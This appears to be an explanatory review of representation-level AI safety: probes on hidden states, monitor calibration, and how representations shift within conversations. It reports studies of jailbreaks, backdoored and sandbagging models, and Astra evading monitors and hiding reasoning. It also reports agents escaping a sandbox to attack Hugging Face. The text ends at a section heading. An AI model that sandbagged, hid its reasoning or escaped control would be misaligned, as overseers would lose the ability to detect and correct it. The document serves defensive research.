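# Monitoring the meaning of a language model's hidden states: representation-level alignment and defence

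## What is a hidden state, and how can a monitor read it?

As a large language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text at each stage of the computation. Researchers call each list a hidden state, or activation. Representation-level safeguards read, train or change these hidden states. The more common output-level safeguards train or judge a model by the text it receives and produces. For example, developers teach a chat model to decline certain requests, or run a filter over prompts and replies. A monitor that reads hidden states is meant to detect harmful activity from them alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind already uses such monitors in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

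### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through L layers, each of which revises every vector. The vector for token t after layer l is called a hidden state, written h(l,t). After the last layer, the model multiplies h(L,t) by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each entry in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

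The number of layers and the size of each hidden state vary between models. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) examines eleven open models, the smallest of which is the original GPT-2 from 2019, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 32,000 hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, or about 131 million numbers. That is too many to inspect by eye, so a monitor has to select a few hidden states and reduce them to something simple.

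Layers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, add to the vector they receive and do not replace it. Leaving out some rescaling, the update is:

h(l,t) = h(l−1,t) + attention + MLP

The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens (in ordinary chat models, only earlier ones). The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum as a "residual stream", a channel through which layers pass information to one another. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some components do little besides this cancelling.

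They also point out that one could rotate the whole space of vectors, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So we have no particular reason to expect any single number in a hidden state to mean anything by itself. Any meaning we can find is more likely to lie in combinations of the numbers.

The content of h(l,t) changes along two axes. The first is depth, as the same token passes from layer to layer. The word "bank" enters the model as nearly the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about mortgages, and the difference appears only as attention brings in the neighbouring words. Saglam and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole passages when they took hidden states for scientific abstracts from six fields and tried to separate each pair of fields with a flat boundary. Most pairs separated cleanly, and increasingly so toward the final layers.

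At a fixed layer, the hidden state also changes over time, from one token to the next. Each new token has more text before it, so the hidden state at the end of a long conversation can carry information that no earlier one could.

### Directions and the linear probe

A direction is a vector in the same space as the hidden states, along which a concept such as harmfulness or factuality appears to vary. One simple recipe is to average the hidden states of many harmful requests, average those of many harmless ones, and subtract. To measure how far a hidden state h lies along a direction w, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. This is the dot product, w·h. To compare two directions u and v, one uses their cosine similarity:

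cos(u,v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. It equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is an empirical hypothesis, and it holds only in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, finds support for the claim that some concepts correspond to directions, but substantial evidence that not all do.

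A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. The linear probe, the simplest, has the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train it, one collects hidden states from a chosen layer, labels each as harmful or harmless, and adjusts w and b until p comes close to the labels. The language model itself stays as it was. (A working monitor must also combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict, for which there are several designs.)

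Suppose a toy model has only three numbers per hidden state, and a probe has w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −0.5. At a shallow layer, a token's hidden state is (0.2, 0.4, 0.2). The probe computes 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −1, and sigmoid(−1) is 0.27. Several layers later, the same token's hidden state is (1.5, 0.1, 0.4). The probe now computes 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the probe flags the token as harmful only at the deeper layer.

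The deeper layers may represent what the request was really about, but the 0.73 is evidence of this only if w stands for harmfulness at both depths. Suppose a new probe trained on the deeper layer has w′ = (−0.5, 0, 1) and the same b. For the same hidden state, it gives −0.75 + 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.85, so p is 0.30. The cosine similarity of w and w′ is 0, so the old probe would have been measuring something unrelated to harm at the deeper layer and raised its alarm by coincidence.

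In real models, the direction that represents a concept often changes substantially from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares each concept's direction at the start and end of the band of layers in which the concept takes shape. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the mean cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.285, and in 15.4% of combinations it is below 0.1, which is close to a right angle. Some directions rotate less. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the direction for a risk-taking persona kept a similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers, while the other directions rotated further.

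How much accuracy a probe loses on another layer depends on how well the two layers' directions align. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves, for a simplified network that classifies coloured shapes, that a shape probe trained on red examples carries over to blue ones exactly to the degree that the two shape directions align. If the cosine between them is negative, the probe points the wrong way. The proof concerns two contexts rather than two layers, but the geometry is the same. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that a decoder fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy, and that the loss grows as the statistics of the two layers diverge. They call this change across layers representational drift, a term also used for changes of meaning within one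 conversation. The cautious practice is to train a separate probe for each layer, or at least to check the cosine before reusing one.

### Earlier ways to read the middle layers

A probe is trained on labelled examples to detect one property chosen in advance. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, requires neither labelled examples nor a chosen property. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to a hidden state from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers. Repeating this at every layer gives a list of next-token predictions for each one. Predictions from early layers tend to be vague or odd, and those from later layers get closer to the model's final answer.

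The trick assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, but often they don't. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable guesses from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. Their fix, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction for each layer (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector) before the unembedding matrix. Its guesses are far better, but they are still about the next token. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, warns that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

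*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for getting whole phrases out of a hidden state. The method runs the model on a source text and copies one hidden state. It then runs the model on an unrelated prompt, such as a few words, each repeated after an arrow, followed by a placeholder. When the computation reaches the placeholder, the method replaces its hidden state with the copied one and lets the model continue. The text that follows reflects what was in the copied state, since nothing else from the source is carried over. On the last token of "Alexander the Great", taken layer by layer, the method produced first "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression", and only later the Macedonian king.

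That example shows how the hidden state changes from layer to layer better than any probe score does. The method's weakness is that the layers after the transplant can add information, so the text may include things the hidden state did not contain. An ordinary model is also not trained on such transplants, and Barez and colleagues note that the reading can be distorted. Later researchers have therefore trained models specifically for this task, called activation verbalisers.

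### Decodable, used, and correctly labelled

Suppose a probe sorts harmful from harmless requests with 95% accuracy on examples it has not seen. Concluding that "the model knows the request is harmful" requires more evidence than this, because it means claiming that the information can be decoded from the hidden states, that the model uses it, and that it is information about harm at all.

The probe's accuracy is direct evidence that the information can be decoded, but a powerful enough probe can find patterns in almost anything. The usual check, described by Barez and colleagues, is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot pick up.

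Showing that a model uses the information along a direction w requires changing the hidden state h. Researchers can remove the component of h along w, replacing h with h − (w·h/|w|²)w, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the removed information probably mattered, though the removal may have damaged something else. If it does not, the model may have relied on a second copy of the information elsewhere. Researchers can also steer the model by adding w to h and check whether its behaviour shifts as expected.

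The label is the hardest to check. The harmful examples in a training set might also be shorter, ruder, or mostly from one website, and a probe that had learned any of these traits would score just as well. Testing it on more examples from the same set will not expose the error. That requires harmful examples without these traits, or harmless examples with them.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested all three claims with a single probe, which they trained to predict which of two tasks the model Gemma-3-27B would choose to do. On unseen tasks, the probe's scores correlated at 0.87 with the preferences revealed by the model's choices, so the information was decodable. Changing it also changed the choice. When they added the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, the chance that the model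 chose the boosted task went from about 1% to about 99% across the range of steering strengths. Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32, so the best layer for reading a direction may not be the best layer for changing it.

To test the label "preference", they instructed the model to play an evil character. The probe had scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below benign ones under the default assistant, but it scored them 1.15 points above under the evil character. A comparison probe, on a separate text-reading model given the same conversations, showed no such reversal. This suggests that the direction tracks what the current character favours, not just the topic of the task. The result supports the label, but it is a problem for monitoring, because a detector that treated the low end of this direction as "harmful", based only on the default assistant, would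 have worked backwards under the evil character.

Barez and colleagues think that decodability is often enough for detection. Their example is a model that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. A direction built from a few contrasting prompts, unrelated to the trigger, separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and nobody had to show that the model used that direction. Their view seems right as long as the inputs a monitor sees in use resemble those it was tested on. But a probe that relies on something merely correlated with harm will fail when the correlation breaks, and some users have a strong incentive to break it.

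### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

A probe gives a score, and an operator has to set the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces them. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.5 flags the deeper state and a threshold of 0.8 flags neither state.

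Papers often report AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it can make them look better than they are in practice, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. A practical monitor needs a high true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which a high AUROC does not guarantee.

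Setting the threshold, or calibrating it, therefore means deciding how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weight 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on innocent questions that resemble attacks. They used validation data, separate from the training and test examples, so that the threshold was not fitted to the examples used to test it. The threshold still works well only if the validation data resemble what users actually send.

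A monitor can be tested on a fixed set of attacks, called a static test, or against an adaptive attacker, who chooses inputs with the defence in mind. In both cases, researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. This can be lower than the monitor's miss rate, since the model may refuse a request that the monitor let through. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 2.41% of harmful prompts altered with publicly known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past safeguards) and 42.46% of prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten for the test. They label the rewritten set "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini rewrote each prompt only once and without feedback, so an attacker who could see the monitor's responses and try again might well do better.

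## Why move safety checks from text to internal representations?

The proposal to monitor the meaning of hidden states comes from a paper about an attack, *In-Context Representation Hijacking* by Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025). They found that safety-trained models, including commercial ones, can answer a harmful request whose wording looks innocent. They blame safeguards that focus mostly on the surface of the text, and want defences that "continuously monitor, or are inherently robust to" the changing meaning of representations throughout the forward pass (one run of the text through all the model's layers). They call "representation-level alignment and defense" a new research frontier. In the abstract of the version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, they still conclude that alignment "should instead operate at the representation level".

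Yona and colleagues call for both continuous monitoring and inherent robustness. Monitoring adds a detector without changing the model, while inherent robustness requires a different model whose safeguards keep working when a word's meaning shifts in context. They want the defence to span the whole forward pass because they suspect that refusal may depend mostly on early layers, while some of the meaning settles only in later ones. They also consider that a hidden state may hold a mixture of innocent and harmful meanings, with too little of the harmful one to trigger a refusal. Checking later layers would help if the problem is timing, but a mixture would also require a more sensitive check.

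They acknowledge that they tested no mitigation. Their results are evidence of a gap in the safeguards of the models they attacked, but don't show whether representation-level safeguards would close it. Their criticism also applies to some methods that already work on hidden states, since they count a fixed refusal direction among the checks that a change of meaning can defeat.

### Earlier work on concepts inside the model

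Researchers aimed to find and change safety-relevant concepts inside models before this proposal. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the field its name. It takes a top-down approach, starting from a concept such as honesty, harmlessness or power-seeking and looking for it in the hidden states, instead of building up from individual neurons.

A year later, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted one average hidden state from another, as described earlier, to get a single refusal direction for each chat model. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed at every layer and token, they largely lost the ability to refuse, and with it added, they refused harmless instructions too. Refusal training had apparently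 left something simple inside these models, which helps both people building monitors and people trying to switch refusals off.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and finds that they differ. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks that the model cannot do or that the user has not specified. Steering along any of these directions still produces much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. A single direction can therefore be used to control refusal, but it describes the mechanism poorly, and a monitor that tracked only this direction could miss other components of refusal.

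### The argument and its premises

The general argument for representation-level safety is that a safeguard that checks only text can miss a hidden meaning, but a model that acts on that meaning must represent it somewhere in its hidden states. A monitor that reads those states could therefore detect it.

Text can hide a request's meaning from a keyword filter, a classifier that processes one message at a time, or a classifier much weaker than the model it protects. The model computes h(l,t) only from its weights and the tokens up to t, so a sufficiently capable reader could work out from the same text whatever the hidden state reveals about the request. Text therefore mostly doesn't hide meaning from a classifier that is as capable as the model and has access to the same context. Even then, using hidden states saves computation, because the model has already interpreted the request, and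 shows how that particular model interpreted it.

The claim that a model must represent a meaning to act on it is almost logically necessary, at least in a weak form. Suppose two prompts end in the same question, but the earlier text makes it innocent in one and harmful in the other. If the model answers each one according to its context, its hidden states must differ between the two, because it computes the answers from them. But the difference need not be anything we would call harmfulness. For example, a model could represent a forged banknote well enough to describe it without representing forgery as something to refuse.

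*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted a harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the position just after it, and showed by intervention that the two work separately. A model may continue to represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal, so a monitor for harmfulness could catch some requests that the model fails to refuse. It could not catch a harmful purpose that the model doesn't need to infer. For example, a model can explain how a lock works without representing the burglary the user has in mind.

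The last step, from "the model represents it" to "a monitor could detect it", is the weakest. A probe detects what it was trained to detect, at the place in the model where it was installed. Even then, it may stop working when the hidden states shift a little. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested safety classifiers that read embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) under small shifts of the kind a model update might cause. A shift of about one degree lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. The classifiers' average confidence fell by only 14%, and they made 72% of their errors with high confidence, so an operator watching the confidence scores would have had little warning. A separate text classifier avoids this particular problem, because updating the main model does not change how the classifier reads words.

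### Safe behaviour, fragile inside

Another argument for checking internal representations concerns the model rather than its users. A model that refuses every request in a test might be robustly safe, or a small change might make it comply. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models with an "audit gap", their term for the difference between what an observer can certify and what an intervention can bring out.

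They started from three small open chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each, they trained a "dissociated" version that refuses harmful requests in ordinary use but complies when somebody adds a small fixed vector to its hidden states at one middle layer. They then audited both versions in the same way. The table gives the range across the three pairs.

| Test by Jiang and colleagues | Originals | Dissociated versions |
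|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 0–13% | 0–5% |
| Compliance after a small optimised change to hidden states | 3–48% | 54–86% |
| Compliance after steering along a harmful direction | 0–17% | 83–96% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning before 80% compliance | 10–25 | 5 |

Random changes to the hidden states, equal in size to the optimised ones, produced harmful compliance in at most 12% of cases, so the dissociated models were not just sensitive to any change of that size.

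This result counts against the simplest version of representation-level safety, though it looks like a good argument for the general approach. Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe on each original model to tell refusals from compliant answers. Its AUROC was about 1 on both the original and dissociated models, so it did not reveal the difference between them. The probe used hidden states averaged over the model's reply, but the difference was at the last token of the prompt, where the dissociated model's middle-layer states were close to those of an openly harmful model. A probe at that token, using the right direction, might have detected the difference. But to find that direction, the researchers needed to compare the model with a harmful version of it, which they had made by fine-tuning. They recommend that auditors intervene on a model as well as observe it.

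Jiang and colleagues show that such models can exist, but do not claim that ordinary training produces them. They ran a smaller audit on five public models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of them safety-trained. Of those four, only Qwen2.5-7B stood out. It complied with 16 of 60 requests when steered along the harmful direction, compared with 8 when steered along a random direction. A Llama 3 8B model hardened with circuit breakers, a form of training on internal states, responded to none of the interventions.

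The gap matters most for models with public weights, because their users can edit hidden states directly. Users limited to prompts can't do this, but an automated search for adversarial prompts also succeeded more often on the dissociated Llama (52% of 25 requests) than on the original (16%).

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This has helped output-level monitors because much of the model's planning appears in plain language. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

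That source of evidence may be getting worse. OpenAI acknowledged in its September 2026 *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decline also occurs when the model isn't told to hide. The card reports decreases on OpenAI's standard evaluations, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*.

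OpenAI adds that it saw no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought. Developers could also monitor what a model does, so this conclusion does not specifically endorse hidden-state monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) mentions both actions and activations as possible routes.

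The November study also gives reasons to expect the trend to continue. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing anything down, as are models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write.

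According to Kahn, part of Astra already uses one such architectural change, recurrent depth, in which tokens pass several times through the same block of layers without the model writing anything in between. Studies of the technique report the same performance with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a reason to copy it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that chain-of-thought monitoring could become harder even without such changes. He and his colleagues said they had limited their use of recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself.

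In the most extreme case, models do all their reasoning in vectors. An ordinary model chooses a token and reads it back in, whereas a continuous thought model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input for a number of steps before it writes an answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing number of such designs, which give up a readable trace for efficiency.

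*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tests whether a monitor can catch bad reasoning in a continuous thought model, which reasons in its hidden states instead of in text. Ramjee trained a small model of this kind, based on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on 10,000 everyday social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The training also planted two triggers. An arming trigger makes the model reason immorally in its hidden states while still giving a moral answer. A release trigger makes the model give the immoral answer, but only if it is already armed.

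On 1,000 held-out situations, the model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time with no trigger, 93.8% with the release trigger alone and 91.7% with the arming trigger alone. With both triggers, 87.6% of its answers were immoral. Until the release trigger appeared, it would be hard to tell from the answers alone that the model was armed.

Ramjee then trained linear probes on pairs in which the answers differed (both triggers against the release trigger alone) and tested them on pairs in which the answers looked the same (the arming trigger alone against no trigger). Accuracy was 89.4% at the first of six latent steps and fell at every later step, to 58.3% at the sixth (chance is 50%). Ramjee interprets this as the model planning the immoral course early, then suppressing it as it settles on an acceptable answer. If so, a monitor that checked only the last state before the answer would miss most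 of the evidence of that plan.

The design does not rule out that the probe merely learned to detect traces of the arming trigger. That token is present on the armed side of both comparisons, so such a probe would transfer just as well, and the traces could easily fade over six steps. Ramjee also notes that the model is tiny, that planted misbehaviour may differ from the kind that arises by itself, and that the experiment covers only one design of continuous thought model. The experiment shows that hidden states can carry a usable signal when the answers do not, but it is uncertain whether that signal is immoral reasoning.

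### The reply from output-level safety

Giving a text monitor more text can address much of this. A request may look innocent on its own, but the monitor can also read the conversation that gave it its meaning and the reply, which has to make sense to the user to be useful. Exchange classifiers do this by judging a reply together with the conversation before it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides evidence against the idea that safety work on text has reached its limit, although it doesn't test the specific weakness that Yona and colleagues found. Its tests on self-harm and violence use conversations in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intent, although the conversation as a whole can. Astra handled these better than earlier models did. Training a model on its responses to attacks also still brings improvements. Astra's rate of successful defence against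 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

For disguised requests, the choice between monitoring text and monitoring hidden states depends largely on which catches more for the same amount of compute. Showing a text classifier more of the conversation helps much less when the concern is the model's own reasoning. The classifier can't see steps the model never wrote down, and a model that controls its chain of thought can leave out the steps that matter. The classifier could then detect the problem only from the harmful action or answer, which may be too late.

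OpenAI checks both text and internal representations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which activation probes come first, other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Business Today credits the alert to the system as a whole, so it is unclear how much the probes contributed.

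## How do representations change meaning within one conversation?

A linear probe applies the same weights throughout a conversation, so it works only if the direction it reads keeps the same meaning from start to finish. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a direction for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). In both of their main test conversations, the probe's classifications on the topic under discussion were reversed by the end.

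### Measuring the change

The main experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. This stops a probe from scoring well just by learning that "yes" is usually right. Generic questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity. Topic questions cover the conversation's subject, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

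For each question, the researchers supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's reply and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, whichever it would have chosen. They then used logistic regression to train a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual from non-factual answers, and tested it on the remaining 10%.

They summarise the result in a margin score:

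margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum is over questions q, where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual answer, and φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, w·h + b. The margin is positive if factual answers lie further toward the "factual" end of the direction overall, and negative if non-factual answers do.

Suppose there are two topic questions, and that with nothing else in the context, the factual and non-factual answers score 2.0 and −1.5 on the first and 1.0 and −0.5 on the second. The margin is the factual score minus the non-factual score, summed over both questions, so it is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. After a conversation, the scores are −0.5 and 1.0 on the first question and 0.5 and 0.2 on the second. The margin is now −1.5 + 0.3 = −1.2, even though the factual answer still scores higher on the second question.

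A change that shifts both answers' scores equally does not affect the margin. If a conversation lowered all four of the original scores by 3, the margin would stay at 5, but a probe with its threshold at 0 would label every answer non-factual. Lampinen and colleagues saw a milder shift in one conversation, where all answers moved somewhat toward the non-factual side. A monitor with a fixed threshold can therefore fail even when the margin is large.

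### What flips and what stays put

In the simplest test conversation, the model is told that today is opposite day, asked for the reverse of every real answer, and given two examples. Answers to science questions then switched sides along the direction the probe used to separate true from false, and answers also switched sides along a separate direction for ethics. The researchers suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model ought to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, so that the new direction had to separate true from false with or without the opposite-day instruction. Their later results use this stricter probe.

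They then replayed two longer conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, adapted from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the generic facts stayed in roughly the same place along the direction, while the margin for topic questions became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as the table shows.

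| Share answered correctly by Gemma 3 27B | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The answer key marks denials of subjective experience as factual, which is disputable. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the reversal on them was complete.

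The probe's readings also reversed when the researchers held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, so it makes little difference whether the model produced the earlier replies itself. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. Stories had much less effect than the conversations. The readings barely moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more after one about a language model named Gemma that became conscious.

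A change of role can also partly undo the damage. The researchers extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin moved substantially back toward its original value but did not rise above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic facts got worse.

The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became decodable, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted through the later layers, so reading more layers would not have helped. It also did not depend on training the probe with labels. The researchers tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions without knowing the answers. Of 100 runs, 70 found a direction that worked well on generic facts in an empty context. After a long conversation,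 these directions were often at or below chance on topic questions, and often failed on generic facts too.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version changed little. Small models may change less because they make less use of their context. This pattern suggests that the problem will not disappear as models improve. The opposite-day result also held in Qwen3 14B, which comes from a different developer. The researchers could not test Qwen3 14B on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly to begin with.

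The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers fitted another direction at the token just before the answer. In an empty context, adding this vector to the hidden state made the model answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding the same vector made it answer "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, the vector worked as intended. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee the same effect in another.

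Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play, in which the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing. The debate and the weak effect of stories both fit this interpretation well. But they tested few conversations and concepts, and they have not established a mechanism. They read the main hidden states after the answer was in place, so they could not test whether those states cause the model's answers. The steering experiment changed states at a different position, so it does not test this either. Asking the question may also have affected the model's role.

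### Context can build a new structure

Context can also rearrange a model's hidden states to match new relations between familiar words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid and generated long sequences by stepping at random from each word to a neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B received only the sequences. The researchers averaged each word's recent hidden states and plotted the averages along their principal components, the directions of greatest variation. With enough context, the plot reproduced the grid. In another version, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of a ring. Their averages were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides of the plot by layer 26.

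To measure this without relying on plots, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i,j) |h_i − h_j|²

Here h_i is the average hidden state for word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. As the sequence grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions began to improve rapidly. If the same happens in natural conversations, a monitor might detect a new meaning slightly before it affects the model's output.

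The result was different when the words already had their own order. Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order. The usual Monday-to-Sunday ring still dominated the first two principal components, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model followed the shuffled order. A monitor that checked only the strongest components would have detected the ordinary meaning of the words while the model was using the new one. Yona and colleagues suspected a similar mixture of meanings behind the failures of refusal they found.

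A model may also use a structure in its hidden states only partly. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the rearrangement but concludes that models often cannot apply it flexibly. One of its tests requires the model to use the structure several tokens after the walk ends.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models use some of the structure in their hidden states. They mixed sequences from two competing graphs and found both graphs' structures represented at once, at right angles to each other. When they copied late-layer hidden states from one run into another, the first run's preference for one graph transferred almost completely. They think models infer the structure and copy recent word pairs in parallel. The factuality experiments lack this kind of causal test, although this task is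 much more artificial.

### Gradual evidence, sudden change

Why might a model's behaviour change abruptly when its context grows only a little at a time? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example in the context as evidence about which concept applies, such as which persona the model should adopt. Steering works like a change in the model's starting assumptions. Their formula is:

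log[p/(1 − p)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where p is the probability of behaviour that fits the concept, N is the number of examples, and m is the steering strength. The constant b sets the starting point, and a, γ and α are fitted to the model's behaviour.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. After 16 examples, the log-odds are −6 + 4 = −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. After 36, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.5. After 64, they are 2 and the probability is 0.88. The log-odds rise steadily, but most of the change in probability comes in the middle. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would reduce the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 0.5 from 36 to 16.

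Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes/no questions about five personas, three of them harmful. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths they had not used to fit it. This suggests that replies can look normal for a long time while a conversation moves the model close to a tipping point. A monitor that could read the log-odds directly would give earlier warning than one that waits for bad replies. However, the formula describes average behaviour, not probe readings, and the experiments cover only small models and concepts with two alternatives. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

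*Stories in Space* (2026) applies a similar idea to several concepts at once, tracing how a model's answers about them change through a story. It also shows that steering shifts those answers toward a chosen concept.

In the scripted debate, a single message reversed the probe's readings. The accumulation of evidence does not by itself explain this, because earlier messages should have slowed the reversal if they still counted as evidence for one position. The belief account is consistent with the reversal if the model infers the role of the current speaker, which can change from one message to the next.

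### Why sparse autoencoders assume stable features

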